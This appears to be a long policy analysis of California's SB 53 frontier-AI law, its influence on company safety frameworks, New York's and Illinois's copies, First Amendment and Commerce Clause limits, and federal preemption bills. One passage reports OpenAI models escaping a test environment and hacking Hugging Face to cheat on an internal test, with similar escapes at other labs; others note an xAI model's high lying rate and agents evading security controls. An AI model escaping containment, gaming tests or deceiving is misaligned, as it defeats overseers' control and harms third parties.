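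The Midas Project also questioned a Google release that month. According to Gallagher, an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

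If so, SB 53 might have required a report on the earlier date, depending on how much computing went into the model. This alleged gap, too, affected users everywhere.

xAI's best-known departure from its own policy happened before SB 53 took effect. One week after it published the August 2025 version, it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, well above its limit of 50%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming. Since the December framework contains a similar limit, xAI would risk a penalty if it made the same choice today. That is a real change in its legal position, although no later release has yet shown whether it changes the company's behaviour.

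### What other governments learned about incidents

Developers' reports to the state under SB 53 are confidential, and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. So we can't tell from public records how many incidents companies have reported, if any, or whether they reported them on time.

California's law did not cover the most serious publicly known incident of the year. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models exploited a security flaw and were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web.

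The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. The law's clause on models that deceive their developers comes closest to covering the attack, but it is unclear whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deception. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly without SB 53 requiring it to.

Officials in other states had to ask OpenAI for information. A letter dated 4 August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Reuters, Tom's Hardware and a Hugging Face technical report that counted more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. Fifteen states joined the demand for transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Even if SB 53 had required a report, OpenAI would have sent it to California, and these states would have had no right to see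 it.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure that developers report enough information on serious incidents. Governor Newsom had already asked state agencies in September for recommendations on wider reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). But for 2026, reporting is the part of SB 53 with the least evidence of a national effect.

The hack probably did more than SB 53 to change how OpenAI developed its models. According to The Next Web, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. SB 53 did not require the pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said stronger security had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

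### Earlier promises and the EU's code as rival causes

The main reason to doubt that California caused the companies to publish frameworks is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft each had one before 2026. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

The law and the companies' conduct may be similar partly because the companies' practices influenced the law. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more demanding ones failed. It describes governments and companies as developing their approaches together. A company whose existing practice helped shape a law will appear to comply with it almost immediately.

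Many of the developers had also promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and say which risks would require stronger safeguards. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The promise helps explain why xAI had a framework at all, but it was a weak constraint. xAI met its February 2025 deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders, and finished a fuller version six months late. The promise also doesn't explain why xAI issued another version two days before SB 53 took effect.

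The EU's code is a stronger rival explanation, especially for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was available before SB 53 became law, and in August 2025 METR (2025) drew primarily on it to update a template safety framework that companies could adapt. The template's headings include "risk identification", "risk analysis" and "risk acceptance determination". OpenAI's framework has the same three headings with the word "systemic" added, and Google DeepMind's uses the first and last of them. SB 53 does not use these terms, so the EU's code probably influenced how both companies organised their documents.

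Other features are easier to trace to California. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are SB 53's figures. It also adopted the law's list of crimes that a model might commit without human direction. The table shows the most likely source of some distinctive features.

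| Feature | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| xAI's definition of catastrophic risk | SB 53, which xAI quotes |
| xAI's limit on lying in the MASK test | xAI's August 2025 policy |
| OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
| OpenAI's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model | SB 53 |
| OpenAI's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying major changes | SB 53 |
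| OpenAI's section on harmful manipulation of people | The EU's code |
| "Risk acceptance determination" in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | The EU's code |

OpenAI's lower figures do not necessarily mean that it now takes more precautions. OpenAI says the new framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, and it decides on safeguards mainly by assessing what a model can do. A model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon would probably be a concern under either definition. California's wording changed the document, but there is little evidence that it changed how OpenAI tests models.

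The timing most strongly suggests that SB 53 prompted Anthropic and xAI, which both published their frameworks in the two weeks before it took effect. The EU's code had been available for months, and neither the Seoul summit nor New York's law set a deadline at the end of December. The timing is weaker evidence for OpenAI, which published its framework in May. Google DeepMind had been updating its policy every few months since early 2025, so it could have published its April version without any law.

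Changes later in 2026 have still more possible causes. CSIS reports that the federal government became more concerned about frontier AI after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities. A federal testing centre that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. If one of these companies began testing its models more thoroughly that summer, the reason could be either its federal agreement or SB 53.

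### How the evidence does on the three tests

The first test is whether companies do outside California what the law requires there. The six main companies pass on publishing frameworks, though posting them on a website makes this almost automatic. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also promised the same safeguards to users in every state. It is less certain that companies kept those promises, but nothing in the disputes about OpenAI and Google suggests that Californians were better protected than anyone else. Incident reporting does not pass, because the reports go to California and other states had to look for information elsewhere.

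The second test is whether companies would have acted differently without the law. Having a safety policy fails this test, because all six companies had one before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's December revision probably pass, since the companies wrote them to comply with the law, but it is less clear that these documents changed how the companies treat dangerous models.

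Few of the changes pass the third test, which is that other laws and earlier promises can't explain them. The best candidate is xAI's revision of its framework at the end of December, which adopted California's definition. Anthropic's timing is also persuasive evidence of California's influence, although the company wrote its document to meet other legal requirements as well as SB 53. Some parts of OpenAI's framework match no law in force except California's, but other parts match the EU's code, and OpenAI might have published a similar document for Europe alone. The evidence is too weak to attribute Google DeepMind's, Meta's and Microsoft's updates to California.

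SB 53 may still have stopped companies from withdrawing their frameworks, an effect that would produce no new documents. Some companies seem to have wanted more freedom. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, according to Gallagher. Jared Kaplan, then described as the company's chief scientist, said it could not make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic responded by weakening its voluntary policy, but it kept a published framework, as SB 53 required. We can't tell whether it would have kept one without the law, because the EU's code and its own reputation also gave it reasons to.

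## What other states and the companies did next

Vogel's theory predicts that companies already bound by a strict rule will ask other governments to adopt it. In May 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". By then New York had rewritten its frontier AI law to resemble SB 53, and Illinois passed a similar law soon after.

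### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The original bill was tougher than California's law in several ways. Developers could have faced a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, whereas SB 53 lets developers decide what their safeguards should achieve. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, opposed both states' bills and asked New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the RAISE Act. Its *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticized New York's bill for giving no criteria for an appropriate safeguard.

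Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to change it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that New York governors can negotiate changes before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes those changes separately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul as writing that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

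The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the 2025 version with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for a framework. It also repeats California's finding that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

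The amendment made some parts of the law weaker and others stronger. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also dropped a provision covering some models trained to imitate larger ones. But it lowered the threshold for incidents covered by the law from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, as in California. According to CSIS, the amendment also added loss of control over a model, which SB 53 already covered.

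New York therefore ended up with a stricter law than it had before 2025, but one that was weaker in important respects than the bill its legislature had passed. California's law gave opponents of the original bill a milder alternative to point to. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul said the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

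New York still kept some stricter rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay a share of its costs. But New York's law has no whistleblower protections, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That limit makes little difference for a model available across the country.

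### Illinois added an audit

Illinois moved much faster. Legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and eight days later the state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators modelled the bill on California's and New York's laws and sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Vogel's mechanism, since it connects the companies' requests to a legislature's actions.

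The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer. California legislators had added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York had dropped one from the RAISE Act. The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

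The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. It does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company with modest promises could pass easily. But an audit would address one of the main weaknesses of SB 53, which is that outsiders have to find violations by comparing published documents. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have looked at OpenAI's internal records to see which safeguards the company had used and how it had interpreted its framework.

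The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but the duties to have a framework and commission an audit begin a year later.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
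| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes, with a new statement every two years | Yes, with a new statement every year |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

More states may follow. CSIS describes a Massachusetts bill that uses California's thresholds and a Michigan bill that requires audits but covers companies based on how much they spend on computing.

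New York and Illinois adapted California's text, but many of the ideas in it were already in circulation, so the similar wording can make California's contribution look larger than it was. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to CSIS, and lawmakers in different states coordinated their bills. Many companies, researchers and campaign groups advised several governments at once.

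### What the companies wanted

In Vogel's account, an exporter wants a strict law at home partly because its local rivals would then have to meet the same standard. That reason hardly applies to OpenAI. SB 53 already covers its largest rivals, and the New York and Illinois laws cover almost exactly the same companies, so a matching law in another state brings few, if any, new competitors under the rule.

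OpenAI gave a different reason. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that states could create a de facto national standard by passing laws that "mirror one another". He warned that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would take resources away from safety. The essential elements, he wrote, are safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He argued that states should not make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism" because the states agree on rules first and Congress adopts them later.

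OpenAI's position resembles that of the European carmakers that would accept stricter limits in return for a single market. It also suggests a defensive motive, since a company that already complies with SB 53 would have to do little more to comply with a copy in New York, and a copy is much better for it than the bill New York's legislature first passed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that Congress build on the three states' laws and then override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did so, the state laws OpenAI was asking for would have helped produce a federal law that replaced them.

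The company had also backed a very different Illinois bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

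A purely defensive company would probably not have endorsed SB 315, though, because the bill's audit requirement went beyond anything in California or New York. In September, OpenAI also endorsed California bills on independent safety assessments and AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had not previously endorsed because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, a reason unrelated to the cost of following different laws.

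He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although The Next Web, in a headline about the company's later proposals, called it a law OpenAI "once fought". If the headline is right, OpenAI came to support the law after having to comply with it, as Vogel's theory would predict. But by then the company's models had also become more capable and had broken into another company's systems, so we can't tell how much having to comply with California's law contributed to the change.

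Anthropic is weaker evidence for the theory because it endorsed SB 53 before California enacted it. WIRED reports that Anthropic claims to have been the first AI lab to support Illinois's SB 315. That support was consistent with its earlier endorsement, so there is little sign that complying with SB 53 had changed its position.

Many technology trade groups opposed copying California's law. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 315. CCIA had argued the previous year that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without making AI safer. The industry was divided, much as German carmakers had been over exhaust standards.

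CCIA also objected that the state laws focused on large developers even though smaller ones could build risky models. That focus makes it less likely that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws to burden small competitors, since most of the duties fall on the largest companies. They might still gain an advantage over large rivals with weaker safety procedures, which could find an audit more difficult or embarrassing. That would be a bootlegger's motive, though OpenAI hasn't given it as a reason.

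Vogel's theory therefore explains part of what happened. At least two companies bound by California's law asked another state to match it, and legislators in Illinois listened. But the companies seem to have benefited mainly from greater uniformity rather than from higher costs for rivals, and one of them had supported the rule before being bound by it.

### California tightened its own rules

California passed more AI laws while other states were catching up. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that help create a market for independent checks on AI companies. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to recognise organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.

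As OpenAI describes them, these laws regulate assessors but do not require a developer to hire one. Illinois requires an audit but leaves much of the method to generally accepted standards and best practices. The same firm could well register in California and audit a company under Illinois law, and California's rules would then influence the Illinois audit.

On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop tougher safety rules. His order, from the State of California, cites people's apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and AI agents' efforts to get around security controls. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model, from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, had concluded that the idea had lost support,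 since none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included a kill switch.

The resulting recommendations, including the emergency shutdown power, came out on 18 November. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in December Newsom was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster, with preparations starting before the legislature had passed them.

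Illinois may have influenced California, since California's new interest in independent checks followed the Illinois audit law by only a few months. But Newsom's order cites recent incidents as its reason, and California legislators had already considered audits in 2025. The timing alone is weak evidence that California was following Illinois.

### Who sets the standard from January 2027

A developer that operates nationally will soon have to meet the strictest version of each duty. Doing so will satisfy all three states' laws, because they do not conflict. No state has the strictest version of every duty. New York, for example, has a shorter reporting deadline than California but no whistleblower protections.

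Little will change for frameworks in 2027, because a document that satisfies California should also satisfy New York. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents will matter much less, because a company that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will also meet California's. Companies will still have to send separate reports to the states. Those reports will remain confidential, so officials in a state such as Ohio will be no better informed unless another government chooses to tell them.

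From 2028, Illinois will set the standard for audits. Its market is much smaller than California's, but an audit, like the noise report in the motorcycle example, costs about the same however many customers the company has in the state. Large developers are unlikely to give up the Illinois market to avoid an audit. Each company must publish the results on its website, so people everywhere will be able to read them.

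If all three attorneys general sued over the same broken promise in a framework, the maximum combined penalty would also be higher, at $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under California's law alone. These amounts are still small for the companies involved. The risk of being sued by three states might matter more, because a company could have to defend its conduct in three courts, and one attorney general's reluctance to sue would not protect it from the others.

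New York could raise the standard again without passing another law. Its new office can add reporting and publication requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A bill in the State Senate would also add outside verifiers to the RAISE Act. California would probably become the strictest state again on most points if its legislature adopted the November recommendations.

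### Calling the three laws a national standard

Several firms that advise companies on regulation began to describe the three laws as a national standard in the summer of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states and nationwide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. KPMG writes more cautiously that the requirements "could" become a de facto standard as states converge.

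All three reach this view by comparing laws, not by examining what companies did. Wiley read much the same New York text but emphasised the differences, saying that the 72-hour deadline and other changes had created "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the states agree on what a company should publish but differ on when it must report an incident, whom it must pay and who checks its work.

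In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as he says global companies did with the EU's privacy law. Frankenreiter's measurements contradict his claim about the privacy law, but Dunne may still be right about AI developers, because a safety framework is harder to limit to one place than privacy rights are.

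These claims also use "de facto" loosely, since three states now have such a law, not just one. The three together can still have a de facto effect on the other 47, because people in Texas, for example, may benefit from a framework that no Texas law requires. But from 2027 a company's framework will no longer be evidence that California's law is responsible for it, even if that law was the original model.

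The effect of a duty will be easier to trace when only one state imposes it. Illinois's audit requirement is the best example so far, and the clearest evidence would be a first audit published in 2028 by a company that had resisted audits. An audit of OpenAI would be weaker evidence, because the company was already asking other states to require them.

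## What courts and Congress allow one state to do

A company that wanted to stop SB 53 could argue in court that the law regulates too much business outside California, or that the state can't force companies to publish their views on risk. It could also ask Congress to override the law. Congress is the greater threat because it can override a state law without finding anything wrong with it.

### How far one state's rule may reach

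The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read it as limiting what states can do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states.

Proposition 12, California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, does not favour local farmers, who must meet the same standard as farmers in Iowa. The pork industry therefore made two other arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. The first was that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farms that had to change were outside California.

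All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many state laws, including libel laws, securities rules and income taxes, affect behaviour in other states. The producers had relied on older cases about protectionism. In one, Connecticut had made beer sellers promise that their Connecticut prices would be no higher than their prices in neighbouring states.

For their second argument, the producers relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about whether the producers had described a substantial burden and whether judges can weigh an economic cost against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of pigs.

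| Justices | Had the producers described a substantial burden? | Can judges weigh it against the benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

The producers needed five justices to answer yes to both questions, and only four did. But five justices thought the burden could be substantial, and six thought courts could do the weighing, so a different law could still fail this test.

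Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four, emphasised the industry's claim that almost every farmer would have to comply, even those who did not want to sell to California, because packers send different cuts of one pig to different states. The industry was predicting a de facto California effect and presenting it as a legal injury. Packers later set up a separate supply for California, which suggests that the prediction was largely wrong. If companies can't limit their compliance to California, a law is more likely to become a national standard, but they also have a better argument against it under *Pike*.

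SB 53 should pass the *Pike* test fairly easily. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and most of the companies it is known to affect have their headquarters in California, so much of the cost falls on the state's own businesses. Writing and following a framework costs little for companies of this size. Preventing mass deaths is also a more conventional reason for a state to act than objecting to the treatment of pigs on farms in other states.

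SB 53 is more vulnerable than Proposition 12 because its duties don't depend on a sale in California. Proposition 12 regulates only pork sold in the state, whereas SB 53, as written, covers anyone who has trained a frontier model anywhere. Gorsuch's opinion distinguished the pork case from *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which several justices objected to an Illinois law on company takeovers because it could govern deals with no connection to Illinois. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, struck down part of a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when someone resold their work. That part covered sales in other states if the seller lived in California.

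A developer with no customers or staff in California could use these cases to challenge SB 53. The cases would help OpenAI or Microsoft much less, because both do a great deal of business in the state. A court could also uphold the law by reading it as covering only developers with some connection to California. New York's law includes such a limit.

### What a state can make a company disclose

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the company has to disclose:

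- **Plain facts about a product or service.** Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.
- **Other commercial speech.** The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going much further than necessary. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny.
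- **Everything else.** The state must have a compelling interest and must choose narrowly tailored means. Few laws survive this test, known as strict scrutiny.

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is an important precedent for SB 53 because it also concerned what technology companies publish about their own policies. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California called this a transparency measure, but the court held that the challenged reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. To comply, a company had to take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation, which is a political question rather than a fact about a product. California later agreed not to enforce those requirements.

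The same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November 2026. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Both laws apply to out-of-state companies that do business in California. The table summarises the decision as described in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

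| Required disclosure | Type of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Valid |
| Emissions of its suppliers, customers and others | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |
| Climate-related financial risks | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |

The majority compared reports on a company's own emissions to "product warnings in capital markets", because the information is factual and useful to investors. It also relied on studies that found such mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

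The risk reports failed in court because they required companies to make judgments. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly instead. At the January hearing, the judges had already probed the distinction between standardised data and "judgment-driven narrative", according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*.

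The ruling is preliminary and decides only which claims are likely to succeed. One judge partly dissented, and WilmerHale expected the losing side to seek further review. A lower court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the invalid part. The business groups also raised the Commerce Clause, but this decision concerned only the First Amendment.

### Which parts of SB 53 are most exposed

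SB 53 resembles both the valid and the invalid climate rules in part. A new model's release date, languages and intended uses are plain facts about a product. A report that someone has died because a model escaped its developer's control is also mainly factual. The requirements to disclose this information are probably valid.

The framework is harder to classify. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which involves predictions about rare events. That resembles SB 261. But under SB 53, the developer chooses the procedures it describes, and if it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it can say so in the framework. SB 261 and the social media law gave companies less room to avoid taking a side in a political dispute.

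SB 53 imposes its own definition of catastrophic risk, and a challenger would probably object to that. OpenAI and xAI borrowed wording from the law, which is a sign of its influence but could also be evidence in court that the state had told them how to describe their risks.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would struggle to answer two of the reasons the Ninth Circuit gave in the climate case. First, the Ninth Circuit thought voluntary disclosure might be enough. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not always adequately. Second, the Ninth Circuit wanted evidence that disclosure would reduce the harm. So far there is little evidence that SB 53 has changed how companies treat dangerous models.

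The suggestion that California could regulate emissions directly implies that an AI law requiring particular safeguards might be safer under the First Amendment than one requiring companies to explain their safeguards, because it would compel less speech. But it would cost companies more and interfere more with how they develop models for the rest of the country, so it would be easier to attack under the Commerce Clause.

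xAI's pending challenge to California's separate law on disclosing training data may settle some of this. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that refusal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A summary of training data is more factual than a safety framework, so a victory for xAI would suggest that SB 53 is vulnerable too. Even if California wins, the validity of SB 53's framework requirement would remain open.

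Companies can also raise these arguments in defence if the state sues them. California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The defendant in any case that relied on SB 53 could ask the court to hold the law unconstitutional.

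California's rule becomes harder to remove when other states copy it. If California lost in the Ninth Circuit after New York's law takes effect in January 2027, companies might still have to publish nearly the same documents, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

### The Justice Department's task force

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists the Commerce Clause and preemption among the possible grounds for these challenges. The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force.

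An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since the order, argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal agencies can sometimes displace state rules, but only with authority from Congress, which has not passed a frontier AI safety law that gives them this authority.

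On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump's order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). After the department joined the case, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it.

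There was no sign by early December 2026 that the department had sued over SB 53. The administration's main complaint about Colorado, as David Sacks put it, was that states should not make AI models "alter truthful output" to satisfy diversity policies. That complaint does not apply to SB 53, which does not regulate what models tell their users. A Commerce Clause case would have to overcome the pork decision, and a preemption case would need a federal law that conflicts with SB 53. The threat of a lawsuit might still discourage other states from passing similar laws.

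The White House has asked Congress for a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI development. Its legislative framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

### The bills in Congress

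In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

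Much of the draft came from the laws it would displace. It would require frameworks from companies above the same revenue threshold as SB 53, and it defined catastrophic risk using the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage. The maximum penalty was tougher, at $1 million per day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while still letting state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

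California's rule would then apply everywhere as federal law, but the state could not tighten it while the bar lasted. Congress did not impose such a limit on California's car standards in 1990. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling".

It was less clear which parts of SB 53 the draft would displace. The law's transparency report is due when a company releases a model, so California could argue that this duty concerns deployment, not development. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper wrote only that the draft "could" override the three frontier laws.

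The sponsors wanted to preempt some of California's disclosure rules, including the training data law that xAI is fighting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) objects that this law applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI preferred a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

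On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could adjust without a new law, whereas SB 53's threshold cannot be adjusted this way. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports, so officials in a state such as Ohio could see information that California currently keeps confidential.

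In September Reuters reported that senators were considering a draft bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026), summarising the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws, though nobody had published its text. The negotiators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. House plans in November, by contrast, would have let states keep stronger laws.

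| Proposal | Main federal duties or powers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day | Three-year bar on laws about model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, incident reports and outside verifiers | State attorneys general could receive incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Duty to prevent catastrophes, and power to block a release | Would override state AI laws |
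| House plans, November | Federal rules alongside state ones | Stronger state laws would remain |

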